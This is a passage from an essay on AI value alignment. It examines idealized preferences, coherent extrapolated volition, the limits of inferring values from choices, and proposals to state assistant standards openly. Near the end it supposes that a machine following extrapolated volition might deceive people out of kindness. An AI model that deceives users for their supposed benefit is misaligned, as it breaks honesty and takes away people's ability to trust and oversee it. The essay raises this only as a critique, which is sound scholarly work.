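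Even perfect reasoning may not determine what a person would prefer, though defenders of idealized preferences might say it would. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does.

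Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences trapped inside a person's faulty psychology. They see no psychological basis for this. A defender can reply that a person's other attitudes are often enough to work out what he would prefer on reflection. If Joe cares a great deal about his health and regrets eating cake every time, he probably does prefer fruit on reflection. That seems right, but it helps only when his attitudes mostly agree. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues treat as a supporter of purification, doesn't claim that sound reasoning always ranks every pair of options. In *'On the Econ within'*, their reply to his comments, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse purification.

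Requiring consistency doesn't determine what a person's idealized preferences are. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated axioms he defended. He could restore consistency by changing either one, and the axioms didn't determine which. He wrote that such cases call for reflection and that deduction would usually be of little help.

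The choice matters more when someone else makes the correction. Infante and colleagues describe a method for physicians to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient based on her earlier survey answers. The method estimates how much extra weight she gives to losses and then removes it as a bias. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to improve her condition by 10 points or worsen it by 6, and her answers imply that losses count double for her. By her own weighting, the treatment is worth (10 − 12)/2 = −1, so she would refuse it. After the correction, it is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, so the physician goes ahead. The survey can't show whether her dread of getting worse is a bias or something she cares about.

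### Whether the complexity returns

Preference satisfaction appealed to designers because it seemed to spare them from having to specify human values in detail. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that idealization might make those values simpler. People who could choose their own preferences might drop the craving for ice cream that evolution and culture gave them. As people gave up false beliefs, their values might also converge. But whether losing a love of ice cream is progress or a small loss is a value judgment, and values can become simpler because people have stopped caring about something good.

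Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested that neuroscience could help. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing options, including a deliberate one that predicts consequences and a cruder one that repeats whatever worked before. If people would endorse only the deliberate system, researchers might be able to extract a consistent set of preferences from it. Infante and colleagues doubt a similar idea, that consistent preferences can be found in slow, reflective thinking rather than fast, automatic thinking. The slow system evolved later and may mainly assist the fast one, so we can't assume that it has consistent preferences of its own. Muehlhauser and Helm leave several questions open, including which method to use and whose values to extrapolate.

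Another hope is that a short instruction can point to complicated values without listing them. Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an early version of it. "The tallest building in Chicago" picks out one building without describing its rooms. Whether "what we would want if we knew more" can do the same for human values depends on what we mean by complexity. Values are complex in content if people care about many different things. A description is complex if it takes a lot of words or code to pick those things out. The judgment required is complex if someone has to answer many disputed questions of value before writing the description.

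The defenders are right about content. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that a simple measure of value leaves out many unstated constraints, as King Midas discovered when his wish for gold killed the people he loved. This is a good objection to telling a machine to maximize gold or smiles, but it doesn't rule out telling the machine to find out what people value, because that instruction leaves the details for the machine to discover.

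Yudkowsky's formula fits in a sentence, but he says the procedure behind it does "something complicated". He jokes that one could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. To rule this out, the machine needs an account of what makes someone still Fred and what counts as his thinking something through.

It even needs assumptions about reasoning to learn what people want now. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more general form of the formula behind reward models, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

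e^(β U(c))

where U(c) is its expected utility to the person and β is how reliably she picks what she prefers. If a woman values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and β is 2, she picks tea about 88 percent of the time. Now reverse both signs, so that tea is worth −1 and β is −2. She then prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less, and she still picks tea 88 percent of the time. Her choices alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simpler models doesn't solve the problem either.

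When someone chooses tea, we conclude that she likes it because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want. Language models make such assumptions easier to supply. A model trained on a lot of human writing has some grasp of the difference between teaching a person something and replacing him with a plant. Designers no longer have to define every term from scratch, although they would have to check how the model applies those terms in unfamiliar cases.

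Language models help much less with the judgments. A model can report how people use the word "improvement", but people disagree about whether the slaughterhouse improved Lena. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people's judgments fall into several groups with incompatible values. A machine that gave such an answer about Lena would be choosing a side or inventing a compromise.

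Yudkowsky's reply is to have our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that people's own wishes would determine the settings. But the machine needs some procedure to find out what those wishes are, and more than one procedure may yield the result that it is the right one to use. Suppose seven of a club's ten members want to decide things by majority vote and three want to require unanimity. If the club already decides by majority, it will keep majority rule. If it already requires unanimity, the three can block any change. Either rule would stay in place once adopted, so the members' wishes can't determine which one the club should have started with.

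The critics are therefore right that someone must make value judgments in advance. The defenders can still reply that these judgments are far fewer than those in a complete list of human values, and that people can debate a few settings in public. This is an advantage, but each setting can affect many results. Changing only the stopping point reversed Lena's view of pork, and it could do the same for her views on work or religion.

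### Stating the standards openly

Several recent papers respond by making the value judgments explicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for relying for decades on idealized rational agents instead of a deep understanding of human values. *Justice After Identity* treats preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, but not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure to evaluate preferences and to distinguish legitimate differences between people from preventable harm.

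Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most developed proposal. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are morally acceptable. On their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. As Tomašev and colleagues explain, this also changes how we should interpret the ratings companies use to train chatbots. A rater who marks one answer as better may be judging how well it meets certain criteria rather than what she or the user wants. For example, she might enjoy a joke about a rash but mark the accurate medical answer as better.

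This helps with the problem of reshaping preferences, because a good assistant doesn't persuade people to want less so they're easier to please. But someone still has to say who has a stake and what makes an agreement fair. If the women in Andhra Pradesh had negotiated before they thought of clean water as something to ask for, they might have agreed to a standard that left it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have settled such questions.

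*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, adds a fixed minimum to whatever people want. It requires AI systems to be accurate, competent, honest and lawful, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. Accuracy and competence are already part of coherent extrapolated volition, and outsiders can check them today. But a machine following extrapolated volition would deceive people out of kindness if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve. The proposed minimum forbids such deception whatever idealized humanity would want.

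Adopting a fixed rule of this kind means openly accepting the second half of the dilemma, which makes the rule easier to criticize than a value hidden in a stopping rule. The argument that almost any goal requires these virtues is weaker, because it supports them only as means. Fred could be accurate, competent and honest and still want Steve dead, and lawfulness would stop him only where the law protects Steve.
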